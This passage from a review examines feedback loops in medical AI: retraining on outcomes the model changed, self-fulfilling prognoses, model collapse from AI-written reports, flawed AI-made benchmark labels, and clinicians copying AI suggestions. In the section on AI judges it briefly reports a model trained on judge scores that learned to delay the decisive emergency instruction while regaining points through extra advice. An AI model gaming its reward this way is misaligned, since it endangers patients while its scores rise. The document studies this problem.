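They call their study a worst-case analysis. In a simpler simulation with artificial data, the loop damaged the models at first, but they recovered as correctly labelled cases accumulated. But the intensive-care simulation understates the problem for diagnosis in one respect. Its labels change in only one direction, because a hospital cannot overlook a death. A radiologist who copies an AI's "no cancer" can overlook a tumour, so copied diagnoses also reduce sensitivity, as with the 20 missed eyes in the retinal example.

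### When a successful warning spoils the data

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the more a model and the treatment it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, a review, describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When doctors respond to an alert with fluids and hydrocortisone and the blood pressure holds, the alert is counted as a false alarm. Lenert and colleagues add that refitting the model may not be the right response to this apparent decline.

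Vaid, Sawant and colleagues estimated the size of the effect in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), using 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two American health systems. They simulated the use of models predicting death and acute kidney injury, varying how often doctors followed the predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked. They set every model to catch 90% of true cases and compared specificity, so a worse model is one that raises more false alarms.

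In the first scenario, a hospital used a mortality model and retrained it once on the resulting records, and the model's specificity fell by 9% to 39%. In the second, the hospital used a kidney-injury model before building a new mortality model, whose specificity fell by 8% to 15%. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* gives a similar example with sepsis. If a model helps doctors prevent sepsis, it also prevents some deaths, so the records are no longer clean training data for a mortality model. In the third scenario, the hospital used both models at once, and acting on either one reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

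In the second scenario, the problem extends beyond retraining because a developer who never worked on the kidney-injury model still inherits its effects, and may not know that the hospital used it. Vaid and colleagues conclude that no single method of updating keeps models working everywhere, and that hospitals may have to record when doctors use a model. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that an accompanying editorial compared the results to model collapse, the decline of generative models trained on their own output.

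The ranges are wide because the simulation's main inputs were guesses. Vaid and colleagues varied how often doctors follow a model and how much good it does, noting that hospitals rarely know either in advance. The 39% figure therefore shows what could happen under some combination of these values and does not predict the result at a particular hospital.

### When repeated retraining settles down

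Vaid and colleagues retrained a model once, whereas Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, worked out mathematically what happens if a hospital keeps retraining. In one of their examples, a score that predicts emergency admissions gives a higher risk to patients taking a certain drug. Doctors see the score and take patients off the drug, so fewer of them need emergency care. Developers then fit a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and their later outcomes. The new score underestimates the drug's danger, and doctors who rely on it may start prescribing the drug again.

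Liley and colleagues assume that each new model perfectly predicts the risk patients faced while the previous model was in use. If the current model predicts a risk *p* for some type of patient, the next model will predict *h*(*p*), where *h* describes how doctors respond to the score and how well their response works. A higher score prompts more care, which lowers the risk, so *h* falls as *p* rises. There is therefore exactly one value of *p* at which the next model makes the same prediction as the current one.

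Whether retraining reaches that value depends on how strongly doctors and patients respond. Suppose some patients have a 50% risk of death without extra care, and extra care cuts that risk by a fraction equal to the predicted risk, so a prediction of 50% halves it. The first model predicts 50%, and 25% die. The second predicts 25%, doctors do less, and 37.5% die. The third predicts 37.5%, and 31% die. The swings get smaller until the model predicts 33% and 33% die.

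Now suppose that doctors provide the extra care only when the predicted risk exceeds 30%, and that this care cuts the risk from 50% to 20%. The first model predicts 50%, doctors act, and 20% die. The second predicts 20%, doctors do nothing, and 50% die. The third predicts 50% again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Liley and colleagues prove a general version for cases where the risk changes smoothly with the score. If a small rise in the score produces an equal or larger fall in the risk near the point where the predictions would settle, the predictions will end up alternating between two values unless they start exactly at that point. They will converge if the risk falls gradually enough as the score rises.

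The usual name for this kind of problem, performative prediction, comes from a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues that Liley and colleagues build on. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped produce leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is tested on the data that results from its own use. A stable model may not be optimal.

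The first numerical example shows why. The stable model correctly predicts the death rate that results from its own use, 33%. The original model predicted 50% when only 25% died, but fewer patients died while the hospital used it. It also used more staff time, so a hospital short of staff might still prefer the stable model. Retraining doesn't take deaths or staff time into account when choosing between the models, because it only fits predictions to the latest records. The stable model is also wrong about the risk without extra care, which is still 50%, and a doctor needs that figure to decide whether a patient can safely go without the extra care.

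Stability is even weaker evidence of accuracy when the labels are copied from the model's answers. If clinicians copy every answer and the next model learns the old rule exactly, any model is stable, including one that is wrong in half the cases. A manager who sees that retraining no longer changes the model then learns nothing about its accuracy.

Liley and colleagues also show that a better method of fitting the model can lead to worse observed performance once doctors act on the predictions, so a hospital might reject an update that is an improvement. Their proof assumes that each new model uses only the latest data, that the patients and the disease do not change between rounds, and that the hospital never records the intermediate steps of treatment. They propose remedies that relax these assumptions. Developers could model the treatment explicitly, change how doctors respond instead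 of changing the model, or leave a randomly chosen group of patients without a score (a holdout). They add that repeated updating is harmless if a score only informs patients and nobody acts on it.

### Predictions that make themselves true

In Liley and colleagues' model, doctors give more care to patients at higher risk, so predictions tend to be self-defeating. When treatment is scarce or burdensome, doctors may instead reserve it for patients with good prospects, which can make predictions self-fulfilling. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the better outlook, whose tumours grow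 slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would have benefited.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hospital has 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones, and that all of them used to receive radiotherapy. Sixty with slow tumours and 40 with fast ones survived six months. Under the new policy, the 60 still survive, because radiotherapy made no difference to them, but only 20 patients with fast tumours do. Twenty more people have died. Because the survival gap between the two groups has widened, the model's area under the curve has risen from 0.60 to 0.71, and a monitoring team that looked only at that figure would report an improvement.

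van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever a treatment that helps every group used to go to everyone and now goes only to patients with good predicted outcomes. In their numerical experiments, harmful policies sometimes raised the area under the curve by more than 0.1, and this did not require one group to respond much better to treatment than the other. The opposite error is possible too. If nobody used to receive a helpful treatment and high-risk patients now do, the area will fall because the treatment is working, and a hospital may withdraw a useful model.

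Checking calibration, the match between predicted and observed risk, would reveal the problem in the example, because the model predicted 40% survival for fast tumours and the hospital observed 20%. But van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model which is perfectly calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes. If a model is perfectly calibrated before deployment and then changes outcomes, for better or worse, it must therefore become miscalibrated. Miscalibration gives the hospital a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether patients benefited.

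Their analysis covers a single deployment, and retraining makes matters worse. A model refitted to the new records will predict 20% for fast tumours and the hospital will observe 20%, so the mismatch will disappear. Because the policy stays the same, the model is now stable and well calibrated but still harmful. The cancer-drug example in the 2019 article has the same problem.

The proofs use a deliberately simple case with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. Real treatment varies more, and some patients with fast tumours would probably get radiotherapy anyway, so the records would contain some evidence of its benefit. Still, van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance, which is misleading here. They recommend randomly assigning some caregivers to work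 with the model and others without it, then comparing how their patients fare.

### Telling a feedback loop from ordinary change

Simulations include the feedback loop and little else, but in a real hospital, new patients, equipment and habits also change how a model performs. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) followed two models in daily use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. For one, which predicted suicidal thoughts or attempts, staff at first had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 that number jumped to 136 because the hospital had begun applying the model to a much wider population. Among the kind of patients it was originally used for, the number was 22.

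The other model predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. In the last year of the study, there may have been fewer returns than it predicted. Davis and colleagues note that this could mean care had improved or the model had become less accurate, and it was impossible to tell which from the figures alone. Refitting would be right if the patients had changed, but if better care had prevented the returns, refitting could teach the model that high-risk patients are safe. Davis and colleagues describe this as updating away useful signals, and list it among the problems that hospitals have no established practice for handling.

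To separate the two explanations, a hospital would need to know which patients had doctors who saw a prediction, and what those doctors did in response. That information would also show how often people go along with the model, a rate the simulations had to assume. For copied labels, this is the copy rate, which experiments with human readers can measure directly.

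## Training experiments with AI-written records and AI-made labels

The simulations in the previous section altered yes-or-no labels and outcomes. Hospitals now also use language models to draft whole reports and notes, and developers may train later models on that text. A drafted report can go wrong in ways a single label cannot, such as by leaving out a finding that nobody then looks for. Several research groups have trained models on AI-written text or AI-made labels and compared the results with human work they had set aside.

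### Why rare events disappear first

The best-known experiment of this kind used non-medical text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the previous one. They called the resulting decline model collapse. The models first lose the rare parts of the original data and, after enough generations, most of its variety.

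The main cause in their account is chance. If one radiology report in 1,000 mentions a certain fracture, and a model that has learned this rate exactly writes 1,000 new reports, there is a 37% chance that none mentions the fracture. In that case, a model trained only on those reports will never mention it, and neither will later models trained only on its reports. Imperfect models and training methods add further errors.

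The experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and a collection of Wikipedia articles. Shumailov and colleagues measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 20 means the model predicts each next word about as well as a guess among 20 equally likely words. When later generations trained without any original text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the models got only slightly worse.

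### Four generations of medical records

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained successive generations of a model on medical data. They trained the first, generation 0, on records written by people and used it to produce a synthetic set. They trained each later generation only on the previous generation's output, starting again from the same pretrained model. Because every generation had the same starting point, any decline had to come from the data.

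| Original data | Model | Change by generation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 216,307 radiology reports | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200 |
| 790 general clinical notes | GPT-2 | Distinct medical terms fell from 656 to 222 |
| 1,000 glaucoma notes | Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters) | Terms for types of glaucoma fell by 78.5% |
| 9,464 discharge summaries | GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) | Practical instructions fell from 7.89 to 1.18 per 1,000 words |
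| 9,781 chest X-rays with reports | R2GenGPT, which writes a report from an image | False reassurance rose from 13.3% to 40.3% |
| 5,534 chest X-rays | An image generator | Share of male patients rose from 53% to 70% |

In the radiology reports, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample by generation 4, and pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart made up most of what remained. In the glaucoma notes, the diagnostic terms disappeared, but the vocabulary more than tripled because the model was adding irrelevant words. Anyone who monitored only vocabulary would have thought the notes were getting richer.

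The X-ray report experiment is the closest to hospital practice, because the model received real X-rays throughout and only the reports were synthetic. He and colleagues define false reassurance as reporting "no acute findings" on an X-ray that shows a critical abnormality. The rise in false reassurance to 40% comes from this experiment alone, though the abstract presents it as a general result. By generation 4, fewer than 1% of the reports differed from one another. The rate of invented findings stayed at about 20%, so the reports got worse mainly by omitting findings.

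The results for individual diseases are less reliable. In one analysis, detection of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) fell from 82% to 30%. In another, the share of X-rays on which the model reported a pneumothorax rose from 34% to 95%, although it also classified 95% of the X-rays as normal. The counting method may explain these inconsistencies. For the first analysis, He and colleagues searched the reports for keywords and checked the 30 characters before each one for a negation. In a phrase such as "no focal consolidation, pleural effusion or pneumothorax", the "no" is more than 30 characters before "pneumothorax", so the search would count a normal report as a collapsed lung. If the second analysis used a similar search, the rise to 95% may only reflect the model repeating a stock phrase.

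He and colleagues also asked two physicians to edit 100 discharge summaries until they were fit for use. The summaries covered 25 patients, with one from each of four model generations for each patient, and the physicians did not know which generation had written which summary. They changed 57% of the text in the first generation's summaries, 65% in the second's and about 88% in the third's and fourth's. The first generation had trained on real summaries, so the model was already poor before any generation trained on AI-written ones.

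### What the design exaggerates

No hospital replaces all its human records with AI text at each retraining, and He and colleagues acknowledge that contamination in practice may be more gradual. The two physicians edited summaries to measure quality, but no model trained on the edited versions, so the conclusion that mandatory human review would prevent the decline is plausible but untested.

GPT-2 received only the heading "Findings:" and wrote text that usually follows it, so its radiology reports did not describe actual patients. A system that drafts reports from real scans has a source of variety that GPT-2 lacked, although the X-ray experiment suggests that real images alone do not prevent the decline.

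The settings for generating text probably account for much of the speed. He and colleagues ran GPT-2 at a "temperature" of 0.7, a common setting that makes unlikely words even rarer. It raises the odds of each choice to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43. If a single word decides whether a report mentions a finding that belongs in 5% of reports, the first model will mention it in 1.5% of its reports, the second in 0.25% and the third in 0.02%, even when each model learns its training data perfectly. Chance would have little effect, because a 5% finding appears nearly 11,000 times in 216,307 reports. Products that use similar settings would have the same bias, but developers can change the settings.

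The models were also small by current standards. Larger ones might hold up better, but Qwen3-8B, which is about 65 times the size of GPT-2, also declined. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) found mathematically that larger models generally degrade more once synthetic data differ substantially from real data. The results from small models may therefore overstate the damage by less than their size suggests.

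### Whether keeping real data is enough

He and colleagues compared three remedies: mixing in real data, generating more synthetic data, and filtering the synthetic data for quality. For text, they trained GPT-2 on 5,000 radiology reports. Before the loop began, perplexity on real reports was about 5.4 and the vocabulary was 3,611 words.

| Training data for each new generation | Perplexity on real reports after the loop | Vocabulary of the model's own reports |
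|---|---|---|
| 5,000 synthetic reports | 211.5 | 62 words |
| Synthetic reports, rising from 10,000 to 25,000 | 346.6 | 84 words |
| 25% real, 75% synthetic | 8.2 | 43 words |
| 25% real, 75% synthetic, with filtering | 8.1 | 93 words |

More synthetic data made the models worse at predicting real reports. Using 25% real data nearly restored that ability, and perplexity fell further, to 6.8 with 50% real data and 6.2 with 75%. But with 25% real data, the models' own reports were still extremely repetitive. The filter doubled their vocabulary, but it remained far below the original. In the image experiment, filtering made 25% real data almost as effective as 50%. The filter keeps the synthetic examples that most resemble real ones, so it needs human records for comparison.

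In these experiments, each new synthetic set replaced the last. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) argue that this assumption is wrong because data normally accumulate. They found that models avoid collapse if each one trains on the original real data and all the synthetic data so far. Other researchers had concluded that keeping real data only delays the decline, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues reply that the evidence better supports the view that it levels off.

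Keeping earlier data alongside new synthetic data can limit how much error builds up over generations of models. For example, a model estimates the average blood pressure of a clinic's patients from 100 readings with a standard deviation of 20, so its typical error is 2 points. It then generates 100 synthetic readings for the next model. If each synthetic set replaces the last, every generation adds a random error of the same size, and the total error grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the second set makes up half of the total and the third makes up a third, so each new error counts for less. Relative to the first model's squared error, the squared error then grows as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, a sum that never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its title from this limit. According to the paper, the developer doesn't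 need to know which data are real, as long as every model trains on all the data.

This protects against random error but not against consistent bias. Suppose a rare finding belongs in 5% of reports, and each model's reports mention it only 30% as often as its training data did. That is roughly the effect of the temperature setting in the first generation above.

| Training data for each new model | Typical error in average blood pressure, tenth model | Share of the tenth model's training reports that mention the finding |
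|---|---|---|
| Only human data | 2.0 | 5% |
| Only the previous model's output | 6.3 | Almost 0 |
| All real and synthetic data so far | 2.5 | 1.1% |
| Half new human data, half the previous model's output | 2.3 | 2.9% |

With accumulation, the share keeps falling, to about 0.2% by the hundredth model. When half the data is new human data, the share stays at 2.9%. A steady supply of new human records therefore prevents the decline, which an archive of old records does not.

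The theoretical papers disagree partly because they assume different kinds of error. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that when synthetic data accumulates alongside real data, the real share can shrink towards zero without the error growing indefinitely. *Strong Model Collapse* defines synthetic data as data whose distribution differs from that of the real data, and finds that mixing the two does not generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), that proof implies that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as the dataset grows. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) finds that accumulation can prevent collapse when the statistical model is well behaved, but that some models still collapse badly.

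A hospital cannot easily tell whether its retraining fits the replacement case or the accumulation case. Retraining only on its most recent records is closer to replacement. If it keeps all its records, the old human ones still contain no examples from a new scanner, whereas the theory assumes that the true distribution never changes. To guarantee a share of new human data, the hospital must know which records people wrote. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that none of the collapse experiments on image, code and language models offers a way to decide whether an unlabelled collection is contaminated.

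Medical writers have sometimes presented collapse as more certain than this. *Clinical Model Autophagy* (Shih, 2026) argues that medical records will degrade as models train on their own output, and says computer science has definitively shown such degradation to be inevitable. It does not discuss the accumulation results. The paper is theoretical, with no data of its own, and its medical evidence comes from He and colleagues, so it adds no independent support. Its main example is a thought experiment in which a model copies the correct measurement from a cancer scan but describes the tumour as normal tissue. Shih says nobody has yet observed this kind of failure at scale.

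### A medical benchmark with labels from GPT-4

Errors reach a model more directly through labels than through text, because training rewards the model for matching the labels. MedCalc-Bench is a widely used public test of whether language models can calculate medical risk scores from a patient's notes. It has 10,053 training questions and 1,047 test questions. The developers used GPT-3.5 to match patients with questions and GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts, and simple programs then calculated the answers.

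Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, checked the answers. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model with access to web search and a calculator, answer each test question five times without seeing the original label. They kept an answer when at least four runs agreed, or three in some near-misses. Of the 887 answers that passed, 220 differed from the original label by more than 5%. In another 66 cases, Gemini concluded that the notes lacked enough information or did not suit the question. In total, 286 labels were suspect, or 27% of the test set. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin. In another, the program for a coma score had counted an item twice.

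The 27% is an AI's estimate. Three physicians, all co-authors, worked out the answers to 50 of the 286 suspect questions, mostly without seeing the original label or Gemini's. The original labels matched the physicians' answers in 10 cases and Gemini's matched in 37. If the remaining suspect labels were wrong as often, about 22% of the test set would be wrong. That figure may be too high, because Ye and colleagues chose the 50 by how much the two labels disagreed, or too low, because the physicians did not check any of the other 761 questions, including 160 on which Gemini's runs did not agree.

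Errors in the original labels made good models look worse. Four leading models scored 16 to 23 points lower against those labels than against the corrected ones. The Chinese eye-screening data showed a similar effect.

Ye and colleagues also tested how the labels affect training. They trained two identical copies of Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, rewarding each copy whenever its answer matched the label. One copy used the flawed original labels and the other used Gemini's. On the 50 questions that the physicians had answered, both scored 28% before training. Afterwards, the copy trained on the original labels scored 38.4% and the copy trained on Gemini's labels scored 51.9%.

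The gap was 8.7 points on the 887 test questions, but the reference answers came mainly from the same Gemini process that had produced the second copy's training labels. That copy may have gained partly by learning patterns in Gemini's labels, a form of incorporation bias. On three other sets of medical questions, the gap was about 1 point. The 13.5-point gap was measured against an independent reference, but it comes from one pair of training runs and amounts to about seven of 50 questions, which were chosen because the labels disagreed.

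The experiment compared an older model's labels with a newer model's, not AI labels with human ones. Physicians were still needed to establish which labels were better, but they had to answer only 50 questions because they could focus on where the two models disagreed. A second AI can therefore do some of the work of the independent reader in the earlier example of 1,000 cases, provided that its mistakes differ from the first AI's. Ye and colleagues warn that because the five Gemini runs share one model, a consistent misreading of a scoring rule would survive the vote.

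### AI judges as a source of labels

A discharge summary, unlike a risk score, has no single correct answer. To grade such text, developers increasingly use an AI judge, a model that scores another system's output against written criteria. They can then train that system to earn high scores, using the judge's scores as labels.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on this practice in medicine. It cites a test in which eight designs of judge did only slightly better than chance at telling a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed, though they were good at spotting false additions. The X-ray models tested by He and colleagues failed mostly by omission, so these judges would probably have missed much of the decline.

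Training on a judge's scores can also make a model worse while the scores rise. In one cited study, the judge added up points for separate items in a medical consultation. The trained model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and to regain the points with extra advice. Its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's on criteria that physicians had set. Neither this study nor a similar one measured harm to patients.

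Adding more AI judges may not solve the problem, because they can share the same errors. In an evaluation of a children's decision-support system, AI judges agreed with one another more than with physicians, and panels of different models matched the physicians no better than the best single judge did. Human validation is also often limited. In a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, 13 had no validation by human experts, and the others used a median of three experts.

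Several teams have trained clinical models on scores from AI judges. They reported better benchmark results, and two teams also had clinicians rate the answers without knowing which model had written them. Abou Mrad and colleagues found that none of these studies had prospectively compared a model trained on a judge's labels with one trained on clinicians' labels, using clinical measures independent of the judge. ClinAlign came closest, comparing scoring criteria revised by physicians with criteria drafted by a model, but it tested the results only on benchmarks. The article by Abou Mrad and colleagues is a perspective rather than a systematic review, and 19 of its 66 references are preprints, so they may have missed a relevant study.

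One proposal is for developers to train two models that differ only in their labels, one using clinicians' labels and the other using AI labels, and to decide in advance how much worse the model trained on AI labels may perform. This would test directly whether AI labels can replace clinicians' labels, but the developer would need enough clinician labels to train a model. A hospital that buys a finished model cannot run this comparison, but it can compare the model with current care and ask the vendor where the labels came from.

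## Reader experiments on labels made with AI in view

The simulations had to assume a copy rate. Researchers estimate it by showing people cases with an AI's answers, making sure some are wrong, and measuring how often people go along with the wrong ones.

The results can be used to estimate a copy rate, the share of cases in which a reader copies the AI's answer. If a reader copies the AI in a fraction *c* of cases and reads the rest with accuracy *a*, the reader is right in *c* + (1 − *c*)*a* of cases when the AI is right and (1 − *c*)*a* when it is wrong. The difference is *c*, so a reader who scores 80% when the AI is right and 50% when it is wrong has a copy rate of 30%. None of the researchers reported copy rates, so the rates given here are original estimates from their published percentages. They are rough, partly because readers may also compromise between their own impression and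 the AI's output.

### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Radiologists sort mammograms into standard BI-RADS categories, which help decide whether a woman needs further tests. The readers saw a suggested category beside each mammogram, supposedly from an AI but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

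| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Estimated copy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37% |

The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years on the job, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Abou Mrad and colleagues cite the mammogram experiment as a reason to hide an AI judge's verdict from the people who audit the judge.

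The calculation also implies that the three groups would have classified 49%, 57% and 72% of the mammograms correctly without a suggestion. The order is plausible, but the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers never compared these results with unaided reading. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the others, their difficulty explains part of the gap, and the copy rates are too high.

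Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026). They used ChatGPT to write 15 breast cases in two versions each, one with a sensible AI estimate of the cancer risk and one with a misleading estimate. Twenty radiology residents each saw one version of every case. Among the less advanced residents, the share who chose the right next step fell from 77.3% with the sensible estimate to 45.3% with the misleading one, which gives a copy rate of 32%. Among those who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, it fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%.

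Experience seems to have protected the advanced residents almost completely, but the test was easy. The misleading estimates differed from the sensible ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, and the advanced residents typically rated their confidence in the misleading ones at 1 out of 5. The cases were also written descriptions, so participants didn't have to find anything in an image.

### When the AI misses a cancer

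An AI can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy cases in which it had marked something.

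On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. If that drop came from readers accepting the AI's negative result, their copy rate was about 45%. On the false alarms, the share of women they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Hall (2026) concludes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that readers handle false alarms well and that a clean AI result may be riskier.

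However, the improvement may not reflect independent judgment. The AI marked any area that it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy mammogram with three marks, none scoring above 35. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on that mammogram when working alone, but only two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them.

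Another explanation is that readers recalled fewer women overall in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. The study cannot rule this out because every reader did the unaided round first, so the 45% figure may overstate the copying.

False alarms from AI influenced inexperienced readers in a study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without AI. There were three readers at each of three levels of experience, and each group gave 30 ratings of places that the AI had wrongly marked. The inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of the 30 ratings without AI and in 7 with it. The figure fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced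 readers and stayed at 19 for the most experienced.

### Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's

If readers copy the AI's answer because they see it early, asking them to record their own reading first should reduce copying. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. The radiologists checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results alongside the X-ray (the one-step group). Eight recorded a provisional diagnosis, then saw the AI's results and could change their answers (the two-step group). The reference was the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the images independently.

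The AI displayed a red flag when its confidence in a finding reached 60%. The one-step group reported 71% of the flagged findings and the two-step group 65%, but with so few readers, that difference is weak evidence (one-sided *p* = 0.07). Comparing findings just above and just below 60% gives stronger evidence, because they should be similar apart from the flag. At that threshold, the chance that a reader reported a finding rose by 24 percentage points in the one-step group and 11 in the two-step group. The two-step group gave most of its answers before seeing the flags, so the 13-point difference is a fair estimate of the flags' effect.

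The two-step group changed 70 of its 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that had differed from the AI's. Before these changes, it had reported about 61% of the flagged findings. The one-step group reported 71%, which implies a copy rate of about 25% on flagged findings, compared with about 5% for people who had already given their own answers.

Waiting made little difference to the readers' speed or overall accuracy. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, and accuracy was 91% in the one-step group and 90% in the two-step group. The AI alone reached 94%, so neither group gained much from it. On the findings with the most reliable reference, the one-step group was more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%).

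Readers who rarely change their minds are an advantage when the goal is ground truth, and their provisional answers are independent labels whatever they do afterwards. The 60% threshold came from a setting where Mars already used the model to help radiologists label new training data, so the choice between the two procedures had practical consequences. However, when two-step readers disagreed with the AI, they were less likely than one-step readers to want a colleague's opinion. This is a drawback because an unresolved disagreement leaves it unclear who was right.

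### Pre-filled labels in text annotation

Linguists encountered this problem before medical researchers did. They often build reference collections by having a program mark the grammar of each sentence and people correct its output. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) found that programs generally scored higher against these collections than against ones people made from scratch, and that correcting a program's output could lower the quality of the labels.

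Language models have made it much more common for people to label data with AI suggestions in view. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 online workers. The main material was 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Workers tagged each quote with any of 20 themes, and a tag counted if at least three of five workers chose it. Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's tags in a list, in a list described as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted.

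The workers' majority agreed with 40% of GPT-4's tags without suggestions and 81% to 87% with them. The suggestions also changed the apparent mix of reasons people gave for their vaccine decisions. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest reason without suggestions, with 4 quotes, but had 19 when suggestions were listed on the screen. The workers were no faster with suggestions, but they felt more confident.

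Schroeder and colleagues then used each set of human labels to grade GPT-4, as a developer would. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a model for finding the tags in the reference without adding others. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels from unassisted workers and 0.79 against the labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Llama, a model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The models were the same in both comparisons, and five people had reviewed almost every quote.

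The task has no true answers, so neither score is GPT-4's real accuracy. The 0.47 may be too low because the unassisted workers often disagreed with one another, and the 0.79 is too high because of incorporation bias.

The majority vote appears to have amplified the copying. The majority's agreement with GPT-4 rose from 40% to between 81% and 87%, which corresponds to a copy rate of 68% to 78%. If all five workers were equally likely to accept a suggestion, each needed to copy only about 40% to 50% of the time to produce that majority rate. Voting corrects for errors that people make separately, but these workers all saw the same suggestions. The share of GPT-4's tags that all five workers chose also rose, from 8% to 38%, when the answers were already highlighted. Developers commonly treat agreement between labellers as a sign of quality, but here the AI's suggestions increased it.

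Other annotation studies found more resistance to AI suggestions. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students corrected many of a model's mistakes, though the researchers thought the students might accept more suggestions as their trust grew. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested people who checked pre-filled entries in tables of emissions. When they had to supply the right answer for every entry they rejected, they made fewer corrections and missed more errors. But they also wrongly changed fewer correct entries, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. People with a lower opinion of AI were more accurate overall because they missed fewer errors.

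### The copy rates in the worked example

The example in the first section scored an AI and a second, more accurate clinician against the first clinician's labels. The table shows how both scores change when the first clinician copies the AI at the rates estimated above. Rates from dog X-rays or vaccine conversations may not hold for eye photographs, so the table gives only a rough sense of the size of the effect.

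| Copy rate taken from | Copy rate | AI's apparent sensitivity | Second clinician's apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 0% | 57% | 62% |
| Readers who answered first (Fogliato and colleagues) | 5% | 59% | 61% |
| Readers who saw the AI at once (Fogliato and colleagues) | 25% | 69% | 57% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 37% | 75% | 55% |
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 60% | 85% | 51% |
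| Majority of five online workers (Schroeder and colleagues) | 68–78% | 88–92% | 48–50% |
| Screening readers, copying only "no disease" (Taib and colleagues) | 45% | 70% | 69% |

The AI appears to outperform the better reader once the copy rate passes about 7%. On apparent specificity, this happens only above about 42%. Of the medical readers in the table, only those who answered before seeing the AI's output stayed below 7%. Labels from readers who usually judge independently can therefore still reverse the ranking.

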